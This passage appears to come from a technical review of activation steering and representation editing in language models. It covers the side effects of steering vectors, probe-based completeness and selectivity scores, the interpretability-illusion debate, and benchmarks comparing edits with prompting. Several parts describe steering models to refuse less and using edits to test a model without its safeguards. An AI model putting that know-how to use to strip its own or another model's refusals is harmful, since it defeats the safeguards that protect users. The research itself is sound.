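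For each vector, the model answered 96 prompts four times at each of five steering strengths, giving about 128,000 responses per model. The prompts ranged from coding problems and angry complaints to borderline-harmful requests. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a line showing how the score for one changed as they steered the other more strongly. They arranged the results in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The rows cover only the 47 to 52 behaviours per model that steering could reliably change without degrading the text.

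Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control test, steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

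One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. It contrasts elaborate answers, which have more initiative, examples and explanation, with short and punchy ones. Differences in response length explained at most 19% of the variance. Overlap among the 67 categories can't alone explain the pattern, since the strongest pattern in unsteered text accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance. After the researchers removed the main pattern, at least 80% of the significant effects kept their sign. In the Gemma models, most of the effect on core safety behaviours lay outside this pattern, so a developer who watched only for longer or shorter answers could easily miss it.

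### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Steering a model toward behavior A often affects behavior B differently than steering toward B affects A. Cosine similarity between steering vectors, a common shortcut for predicting these effects, misses the difference because it gives the same number in both directions. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, so any symmetric score must get at least one sign wrong for each of those pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

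Even allowing for this, cosine similarity predicted side effects poorly. It explained at most 19% of the variance on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Asymmetry can't be the only reason, because most of the pairs with significant effects in both directions had matching signs, which a symmetric score could in principle have predicted. Similarity to the refusal direction, which some researchers use as a safety check, did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models.

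### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that needs no steered text. It represents the steered behaviour $i$ by its steering vector $v_i$ and the measured behaviour $j$ by a linear probe $r_j$, trained to predict the judge's scores from representations four or five layers later. A matrix $W$, fitted by regression on ordinary responses, predicts the later representation from the earlier one. The forecast is

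$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, r_j\rangle .$$

Using different vectors for steering and reading is enough to make the forecast asymmetric. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, the steering vectors are $v_A=(1,0)$ and $v_B=(0.6,0.8)$, and the probes are $r_A=(1,-1)$ and $r_B=(0.5,0.5)$. Steering A then changes B by $v_A\cdot r_B = 0.5$, while steering B changes A by $v_B\cdot r_A = -0.2$. The cosine similarity of the steering vectors is 0.6 in both directions.

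The table shows the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the measured side effects of a held-out steering vector. It covers the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | What it needs | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | Steering vectors, ordinary text | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
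| Probe without $W$ | Ordinary text | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast | Ordinary text | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Average effect on each behaviour | Measured side effects | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Probe on the actual shift | Steering the model | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Copying the most similar vector's effects | Measured side effects | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

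The full forecast does best among the four methods that can be used before steering the model, but it falls far short of the limit. Across all 67 behaviours, including those the probes detect poorly, its correlation drops to between 0.22 and 0.30.

The forecast is more useful for predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Among the tenth of effects that it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But raw cosine similarity reached 66%, 75% and 67% on its own selection of effects, and a paired test could not distinguish the two methods. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also works for behaviours that have no reliable steering vector.

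The forecast also misses most of the largest side effects. The tenth of effects predicted to be largest contained only 18% to 23% of those that were actually in the largest tenth. Listing the behaviours that tend to change most under steering worked better for finding large effects, though this requires measurements from other steering vectors.

Much of the error seems to come from the probes. Replacing $Wv_i$ with the actual shift in the representations clearly helped only in Gemma-3-12B. But when the researchers fitted new probes to the shifts and side effects of other steering vectors, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. So the shifts contain far more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract, perhaps because steering moves representations outside the range those probes were trained on.

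All these results depend on the judge model's scores. A second judge model largely agreed with the first on the responses it rescored. But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's and the judge's rankings agreed closely enough to meet the study's standard on only four.

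## Measuring whether an edit is complete, selective and small

Ong and colleagues measured side effects in the model's responses, after the later layers had processed the edited representation. Those side effects could come from an imprecise edit or from the way the later layers processed a precise one. To tell these apart, researchers also examine the edited representation itself. Ideally, they would compare it with the representation the model would have computed if only the target concept had been different. Nobody can observe that representation, so every measure of precision relies on a substitute.

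To check an edit meant to make the subject of "The boy with the keys opens the door" plural, a researcher could run the model on "The boys with the keys" and compare the results. This comparison is rough because "boys" is a different word with its own associations, and later positions draw on those as well as on its number. For an edit that removes number altogether, even a rough comparison is unavailable, because every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number.

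### Scoring an edit with independent probes

The most common substitute is a probe that was not used to make the edit. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call this a validation probe and use it to define two scores. Let $P(Z\mid h)$ be the probe's probability distribution over the values of concept $Z$, given representation $h$, and let $\hat h$ be the edited representation. The scores use the total variation distance $\delta$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

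Completeness measures how close the probe's reading comes to the intended one. For an edit that gives the concept a new value, the intended reading $P^*$ puts all the probability on that value. For an edit that removes a concept with $k$ values, $P^*$ gives each value the same probability, and a factor stretches the score to cover the range from 0 to 1:

$$c_{\text{change}} = 1-\delta\big(P(Z\mid\hat h),\,P^*\big), \qquad c_{\text{remove}} = 1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta\big(P(Z\mid\hat h),\,P^*\big).$$

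Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the probe's reading of another concept $Z'$:

$$s = 1-\frac{\delta\big(P(Z'\mid\hat h),\,P(Z'\mid h)\big)}{m}, \qquad m=\max\{1-\min p,\ \max p\}.$$

Here $p$ is the reading before the edit, and $m$ is the furthest it could have moved. Suppose a probe for another concept moves from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.7, 0.3)$, a distance of 0.2. The largest possible distance is 0.9, for a move to $(0, 1)$, so selectivity is $1-0.2/0.9=0.78$.

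Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $2cs/(c+s)$. With a completeness of 0.95, the edit in the example has a reliability of 0.86. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness is close to 0 if the probe gave the old value a high probability. In that case its reliability is also close to 0, whereas an ordinary average of the two scores would be about 0.5.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with the verb left blank. The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject while preserving that of the noun just before the verb when that noun is not the subject, such as "keys" in the example. They trained the validation probes on a separate set of sentences, selected so that the two numbers were unrelated, because otherwise the probe for one noun could have relied on the other. They left the correlation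 in the data for fitting the edits, since most researchers would have to work with it.

INLP and R-LACE use projection to remove the subject's grammatical number. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the representation to the other side of their decision boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which were designed to fool classifiers, change the representation until a small neural network predicts the opposite number, while limiting how far each coordinate can move. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

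| Method | Goal | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Change the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Change the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Change the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Change the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Remove the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Remove the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete and less selective, and no method scored well on both measures in every layer. The three gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. This suggests that BERT may represent number less linearly in its earlier layers, although the scores do not test that directly.

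AlterRep, the most reliable method, also had the most consistent effect on BERT's predictions. Without the edit, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. After it, BERT chose the wrong form almost every time at most edit strengths, as it should if the edit changes the subject's number. The gradient methods could do the same, but only at strengths well past their most reliable setting, where selectivity was much lower. An edit can therefore have the expected effect on the output and still damage other information.

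The selectivity scores are based on only one other concept, and about 83% of the sentences have no noun of the relevant kind before the verb. A selectivity of 0.72 does not measure the edit's effect on tense, topic or word meaning.

### Why removal scores so badly

The gap between AlterRep and INLP is surprising because they use the same classifiers and differ only in how they use them. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is removal itself rather than INLP. A representation with the opposite grammatical number still resembles those of real sentences, but one with no number is unlike anything the probe or BERT was trained on.

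If so, low completeness does not necessarily mean that a lot of information remains. Suppose an edit replaces every representation with the same vector. This removes all information about number, but the probe still outputs probabilities for that vector. If they are $(0.8, 0.2)$, their distance from $(0.5, 0.5)$ is 0.3, and completeness is only 0.4. A new probe trained on the edited representations could not learn to predict number from them.

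Canby and colleagues use probes trained on unedited text because the model's later layers don't adapt to the edit either. If an old probe still classifies the edited vector as singular, the model might too. A researcher needs a new probe, trained after the edit, to test whether someone could recover a person's gender from stored representations, as in the definition of linear guardedness. A removal method can fail the test with the old probe and pass the test with the new one.

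The scores also depend on the kind of probe. Those in the table come from small neural networks. With linear validation probes, INLP, R-LACE and AlterRep all had lower selectivity, and INLP and R-LACE had higher completeness, but the ranking of methods stayed the same. One would expect these differences, since a neural network can also use nonlinear information that a linear edit leaves intact.

### Larger models and an edit without a probe

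In May 2026, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Their method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), finds its direction from the model's own output scores instead of a trained probe. To change "is" to "are", it raises the logit of "are" and lowers that of "is" by gradient ascent on the difference. At the last layer, the gradient is the same at every step, so the edit is

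$$\hat h = h + K\alpha\,(w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}),$$

where $w$ is the vector the model stores for a token in its output layer, $K$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ is their size. Lowering the old token's logit matters because the two vectors may be similar. If $w_{\text{is}}$ were twice $w_{\text{are}}$, a step along $w_{\text{are}}$ would raise the score of "is" twice as much. On Llama, raising only the new token's logit gave a completeness of 0.74, compared with 0.94 for the full method, at almost the same selectivity.

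The table shows results on the same collection of Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

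HDMI did best here and on most of the other grammatical tasks, which came from the CausalGym benchmark. On one task about sentences with a displaced phrase, however, FGSM scored 0.96 on Llama and HDMI scored 0.63, because HDMI's selectivity was only 0.47. AlterRep's reliability was 0.83 on BERT, 0.77 on Llama and 0.49 on Pythia, so a method's score on one model is weak evidence about its score on another.

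The CausalGym scores may also overstate how selective the edits are. The concept to protect there was the type of the most recent preposition. On four of the tasks, every method scored exactly 1.00 for selectivity on both models, probably because the preposition hardly varied within those tasks, so the probe's output stayed the same whatever the edit did.

HDMI's completeness is also hard to interpret. The edit moves the last representation directly toward the plural verb, and the probe checks whether the subject now reads as plural. In these sentences the subject's number always determines the verb's, so the probe's result could reflect either the subject or the verb the model is about to write. Khorasani and colleagues also scored the method only with probes on the edited representation. In one of their examples of edited text, the edit changed "his" to "her" but left "the boy" unchanged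 earlier in the sentence, and the model then continued with "She".

### The right output through an unused pathway

Some researchers judge an edit by its effect on the model's output instead of using probes. Comparing that effect with the effect of deleting random directions, as in amnesic probing, rules out only generic damage. Harm to related information can still inflate the effect, as apparently happened when researchers erased part of speech with SAL rather than LEACE. The output can also change for the wrong reason, as Liu and Chen showed by planting hidden pathways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that ordinary models contain such pathways and that subspace edits can activate them.

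Makelov and colleagues' argument concerns edits that replace an activation's component along one direction with the component from another prompt, as DAS does. For the edit to change the output in the intended way, the component must differ between the two prompts, and the later layers must respond to it. One direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation differs between prompts but has no effect on later layers, while the second could change the answer but is the same for all prompts. They call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

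Suppose the activation is $(4,0)$ on prompt A and $(0,0)$ on prompt B. Replacing B's whole activation with A's gives $(4,0)$, which leaves the output unchanged because the first coordinate has no effect. Replacing only B's component along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with A's changes that component from 0 to 2.83, so B's activation becomes $(2,2)$. The model may then change its answer because the second coordinate is 2, a value it has on neither prompt. A researcher might conclude that $v$ encodes the concept, although the model uses neither coordinate to distinguish the prompts.

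The hidden activations of an MLP are a likely place for this. They usually have four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, so the output matrix must map at least three quarters of those dimensions to zero. A direction in the residual stream is disconnected only if it affects no later component, which is why Makelov and colleagues consider edits there safer. On the task about Mary and John, they used DAS to find a direction in one of GPT-2's MLP layers that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information where earlier work had located it, and confirmed the direction's role with further experiments.

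The same argument may explain why, as Hase and colleagues (2023) found, a small change to an MLP's weights can replace a fact even when the MLP's layer does not appear to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that changing an activation along one direction is approximately equivalent to a weight change of this kind. The new fact may therefore reach the output through a dormant direction, whether or not the layer stored the old fact.

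### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion" and object to the test for it. The test splits a direction $v$ into a part that the next weight matrix sends to zero and a remainder $v_r$. It counts $v$ as illusory if an edit along $v_r$ has much less effect than one along $v$.

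Their counterexample is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used themselves. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, so $v=(0,0,1)$ should pass the test. Replacing that unit's value for $x=1$ with its value for $x=5$ changes the output from 1 to 5. $v_r$ is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and Wu and colleagues calculate that using it instead changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. By this calculation, the test rejects the correct direction.

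The 20% figure depends on $v_r$ having length 0.45, whereas the edit formula assumes a direction of length 1. Rescaling $v_r$ to length 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect, contrary to a prediction in a footnote to the reply that rescaling would make the problem worse. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ then also passes the test, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both directions lead to the same $v_r$. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in larger networks.

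The broader objection does not depend on this calculation. A model's activations vary in many ways from text to text, and some of that variation can lie along directions that the next matrix ignores. Even a correctly identified direction will usually have a disconnected part, so finding such a part does not show that an edit worked for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues would count an effect through a dormant direction as a discovery about what the network can do.

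Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They measure the share of edits after which the model gives exactly the answer the explanation predicts. For the directions Makelov and colleagues found in MLP layers, this share was between 0.0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the unedited prompts. In some of Wu and colleagues' earlier work on the Alpaca model, the share was about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the edit shifted the gap between the two names' logits, which can change without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that Makelov and colleagues found no relevant structure with the MLP edits. This weakens the claim that the illusion is common in practice, but the two-coordinate example still shows that an edit can change the output without changing anything the model normally uses.

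### Measuring with the model's own predictions

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure the information a representation carries about the model's own next word, so they need no separate probe. They split each representation into a component $H_\parallel$ in the concept's subspace and an orthogonal component $H_\perp$. Requiring $H_\perp$ to contain no information about the concept would be too strict, because the two components can be correlated.

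In the paper's example, a model writes "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time, and never "go" or "walks". One coordinate encodes the choice of verb and the other encodes its number. Deleting the number coordinate is the right edit, but the verb coordinate still contains all 0.88 bits of information about number, because "to go" is always singular and "to walk" is always plural. Removing that information too would mean deleting the choice of verb.

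Guerner and colleagues break the correlation by combining $H_\perp$ from one text with $H_\parallel$ from another randomly chosen text. In the example, both verbs then occur as singular 70% of the time and as plural 30% of the time, so the choice of verb carries no information about number. They write $I$ for information under the model's ordinary distribution and $I_q$ for information under the recombined one. $C$ is the concept and $X$ is the next word. They define four ratios, each with an ideal value of 1. The averages cover all the concepts and models they tested.

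| Ratio | Definition | A value of 1 means | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $1-I_q(C;H_\perp)/I(C;H)$ | Nothing outside the subspace reveals the concept | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | $I_q(C;H_\parallel)/I(C;H)$ | The subspace alone reveals the concept fully | 0.50 |
| Containment | $1-I_q(X;H_\parallel\mid C)/I(X;H\mid C)$ | The subspace reveals nothing else about the next word | 0.77 |
| Stability | $I_q(X;H_\perp\mid C)/I(X;H\mid C)$ | Everything else about the next word survives outside it | 0.83 |

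Erasure and encapsulation are forms of completeness, while containment and stability are forms of selectivity. Guerner and colleagues used these four measures to score one-dimensional subspaces found by LEACE. In GPT-2 large, the subspace for grammatical number in English verbs had an erasure ratio of 0.78 and a stability ratio of 1.00, so deleting it removed most of the information about number and left other information intact. Erasure ratios for sentiment in restaurant reviews were much less consistent, ranging from 0.29 to 0.84.

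Guerner and colleagues controlled verb number in GPT-2 large and Llama 2 even though the encapsulation ratio was about 0.5. They replaced the component in the subspace with components from texts of the desired number, and the models then preferred the desired verb form almost as often as they had preferred the correct one before the edit. The same edit failed for grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2, where the encapsulation ratio was 0.34.

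These ratios have problems of their own. The information in $H_\parallel$ and $H_\perp$ should add up to the total, but for the restaurant concepts the sum ranged from 25% to 121% of it. The recombined representations also do not correspond to any real text, so the measure depends on how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs. Calculating the ratios requires sums over an enormous set of representations, so Guerner and colleagues could use them to score a subspace but not to search for a better one.

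### Edited texts as the standard

People can also write the comparison text by hand. CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews in which writers changed the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the noise, and left the rest alone. If editing a model's representation of the original review has the same effect on its predicted star rating as changing the text does, the edit imitates a real change in the concept well.

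By this standard, erasure does poorly. Guerner and colleagues compared the direction of the two effects on five-star ratings, with a loss that is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. With a BERT classifier, erasure with LEACE gave a loss of 0.77. Inserting a component from reviews with the new opinion into the same subspace lowered the loss to 0.58. The same change lowered the loss for INLP from 0.60 to 0.54. As in Canby and colleagues' results, changing a value worked better than removing it. But with a GPT-2 classifier, the loss was 0.99 or 1.00 for all four edits, so none of them imitated the change in the text.

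Edited texts are the closest available substitute for the missing representation, but they are expensive to write and exist for few concepts. A writer who turns praise for the food into a complaint may also change the tone of the review. Many texts could express the new opinion, so another writer's version would give a somewhat different standard.

### Which change is smallest

Size seems easier to measure than completeness or selectivity, since the original representation is known. But it depends on how one measures distance. Suppose representations have two coordinates with covariance matrix

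$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

and an edit has to lower the first coordinate by 2. The second coordinate is free to change. For a shift $d$, the table compares the squared length $d^\top d$, the cost weighted by the covariance, $d^\top\Sigma d$, and the cost weighted by its inverse, $d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d$.

| Shift | Squared length | Weighted by covariance | Weighted by inverse |
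|---|---|---|---|
| $(-2,\,0)$ | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| $(-2,\,2)$ | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| $(-2,-1)$ | 5 | 26 | 1 |

Each of the three shifts is the smallest by one of the measures. Weighting by the covariance penalizes changes more in directions where representations vary a lot, which protects information, assuming the model uses those directions heavily. Weighting by the inverse covariance penalizes changes more in directions where representations vary little, which keeps the edit looking natural, because such changes would be unusual for real text. These two weightings rank the shifts in opposite orders in this example.

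LEACE does not require choosing how to weight the coordinates, because it minimises the average squared change under any weighting. This result holds for edits that erase a concept, but the weighting matters for steering.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* uses a weighting like the covariance. It starts from the idea that an edit from $h$ to $h'$ should change other features as little as possible. If each feature is a direction $f$, the average squared change is

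$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^\top(h'-h))^2\big] = (h'-h)^\top\Sigma_f\,(h'-h), \qquad \Sigma_f=\mathbb{E}[ff^\top].$$

If the features point equally in all directions, $\Sigma_f$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the cost is proportional to ordinary squared distance. Methods that minimize this distance therefore rely on the usually unstated assumption that no direction contains more features than another. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so the paper replaces $\Sigma_f$ with the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text. This equals the covariance matrix when the average representation is zero.

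The paper's method, COAST, keeps the representation's length fixed and sets its cosine with the target direction to a chosen value. Many points meet both conditions. Spherical steering picks the one reached by rotating the representation straight toward the target. COAST starts there and moves by gradient descent to the point with the lowest weighted cost.

In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on each of six benchmarks fell as the cost rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. These correlations combine edits of different strengths, and stronger edits both move the representation further and do more damage, so ordinary distance might correlate with accuracy about as strongly.

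The comparison with plain rotation tests the weighting more directly, and the gains were small. The steering task was to make models refuse less often. Both columns are averages over a range of steering strengths, and accuracy is also averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Steering success: rotation | COAST | Accuracy: rotation | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
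| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Each benchmark has 100 questions, so a difference of 0.3 points is about two answers in 600. COAST kept accuracy up to 20 points higher than adding a steering vector did at the same success rate. Plain rotation performs almost as well as COAST, so most of that advantage probably comes from keeping the length fixed, not from the weighting.

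The weighting also gives little protection to rare features. A feature active at strength 1 on every text adds 1 to the penalty for moving along its direction, while a feature active at the same strength on one text in 1,000 adds only 0.001. An edit can therefore change the rare feature with almost no penalty, even if an important behavior depends on it. The paper's framework lets a user give chosen features more weight, but the user must first know which features to protect and where to find them.

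## How well representation edits control behaviour

A company that wants its chatbot to write more formally can edit the model's representations, instruct it in the prompt, or fine-tune it on formal answers. Benchmarks published since 2025 have compared how well these three approaches change a model's behaviour while keeping its answers useful. A well-written prompt has usually given the best balance, though most of the tests used small models. Edits have clearer advantages for adjusting a behaviour by degrees, removing something from a published model's weights, or testing what a model does without one of its safeguards.

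### Edits against prompting and fine-tuning

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from SAE feature labels for each layer they tested. The model answers ordinary instructions and has to work the concept into each answer, even when the concept is unrelated to the instruction. A judge model scores every answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an answer that repeats the concept in gibberish gets no credit.

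For the prompting baseline, another language model writes an instruction for each concept, and this instruction is placed before the user's request. The results in the table are averaged over two layers in each model. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve for distinguishing text that contains the concept from text that doesn't.

| Method | Steering score, Gemma-2-2B | Steering score, Gemma-2-9B | Detection |
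|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT among the fine-tuning baselines, but it edits representations, so the best representation edit did as well as prompting on the smaller model. On the larger model, the prompting score rose by half and no other method improved nearly as much, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. If prompting keeps improving faster with size, the gap between it and the other methods would be wider in today's leading models, but two sizes of one model family from 2024 are weak evidence for a trend.

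As in the sentiment experiments, the probe's direction is much better at detecting a concept than at steering toward it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the poor SAE result. They report that SAE features come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. Labelled data alone can't explain the improvement, because Wu and colleagues also used it to pick the feature that best detected each concept, and their steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The selection method evidently matters a great deal. Even if SAEs matched LoRA, they would still be well behind prompting on the larger model.

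The AxBench task suits prompting because every concept comes with a short description that an instruction can include. The methods might rank differently for a behaviour that is hard to describe, or that the model tends not to produce when instructed to.

### Counting more of the side effects

AxBench checks for damage only through relevance and fluency. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, which scores 23 methods on 15 measures, again with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods edit activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the weights. One measure is how strongly the answers express the target concept, on the same scale from 0 to 2. Eleven others cover side effects:

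- the relevance and fluency of the answers;
- general knowledge, language understanding, easy maths problems and strict instruction-following;
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias;
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

The remaining three concern transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data.

Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects by expressing each change as a fraction of its measure's range and averaging the fractions. If an edit lowers relevance from 1.8 to 1.4, a fifth of that measure's range, and changes nothing else, the combined score is $0.2/11 = 0.018$. A combined score of 0.11 therefore means widespread damage or severe damage to a few abilities.

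No activation edit on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt baseline without also causing a larger combined side effect. The strongest competitor was A-PSR, the version of prompt steering replacement that edits every layer. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

The prompt has a single strength in this test, and A-PSR can express the concept more strongly if the user accepts more damage, which could be worth it for some purposes. The result therefore doesn't show that prompting beats every edit on both counts.

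Weighting all eleven side effects equally is also a choice, so Yang and colleagues tried a million other sets of weights, drawn at random. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method beat the prompt baseline on both counts in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, these figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage may therefore find an edit that does better than the prompt.

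As a side effect, some weak edits improved the smaller model's general knowledge score. Reversing the direction of the edit removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the target concept and the tested ability are entangled, since a generic disturbance should have the same effect in either direction.

The choice of layer probably made some edits less effective. Every single-layer method edited layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger. In AxBench, difference-of-means steering scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.18 at layer 20. A-PSR isn't affected, because it acts at every layer.

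The scores for concept, relevance and fluency also depend on a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues rely on a check from AxBench in which five people each scored 30 answers. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's scores correlated with one another at 0.57. So the judge is about as good as a person at this task, but because people agree only moderately, small differences between methods mean little.

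### Prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues fitted every method on English text, then tested it on the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, relative to the unedited model in the same language. The last column is the share of the English improvement in the overall score (AxBench's harmonic mean) that remains in the other four languages.

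| Method | Concept gain: English | Other languages | Relevance lost: English | Other languages | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 79% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
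| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

Outside English, difference-of-means steering added just as much of the concept as in English but kept 46% of its overall gain, because the answers lost more than twice as much relevance and also became less fluent. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 lost more relevance outside English, including both kinds of prompting and both kinds of fine-tuning. FLAS, which uses a trained network to generate each edit from a description of the concept, instead lost over half of its effect on the concept.

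A company that tested a steering vector only in English and checked only for the target behaviour would miss most of this. The table also shows that the advantage of prompting depends on the prompt. The fixed prompt, which tells the model to include the concept whether or not it makes sense, reduces relevance in English almost three times as much as the prompt that a language model wrote for each concept.

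### What else changes

Users can notice a loss of relevance fairly easily, but they may not realise that an edit has made the model less accurate. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a feature-steering method called Auto Steer on two Llama models. Accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on the 70B model and from 66% to 46% on the 8B model. Coherence fell from 4.94 to 3.89 and from 4.62 to 2.24, respectively. Simple prompting changed the target behaviour modestly and kept performance at its original level. The study covers one method, one benchmark and one family of models, but steering reduced performance even in the 70B model, which is far larger than those in AxBench and SteerScope.

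Edits made for safety can disturb other safety behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured the results on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. If $y$ is the score on a dataset before the edit and $y'$ the score after it, they define

$$\text{effectiveness} = \operatorname{mean}\!\left(\frac{y'-y}{1-y}\right), \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\big((y'-y)^2\big)},$$

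where effectiveness covers the datasets for the targeted aspect and entanglement covers all the others. Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half of the remaining gap, for an effectiveness of 0.5. If three other scores change by 0.1, −0.1 and 0, entanglement is 0.08 even though the average change is zero. An improvement elsewhere counts as entanglement too, which is reasonable if the aim was to leave everything else alone.

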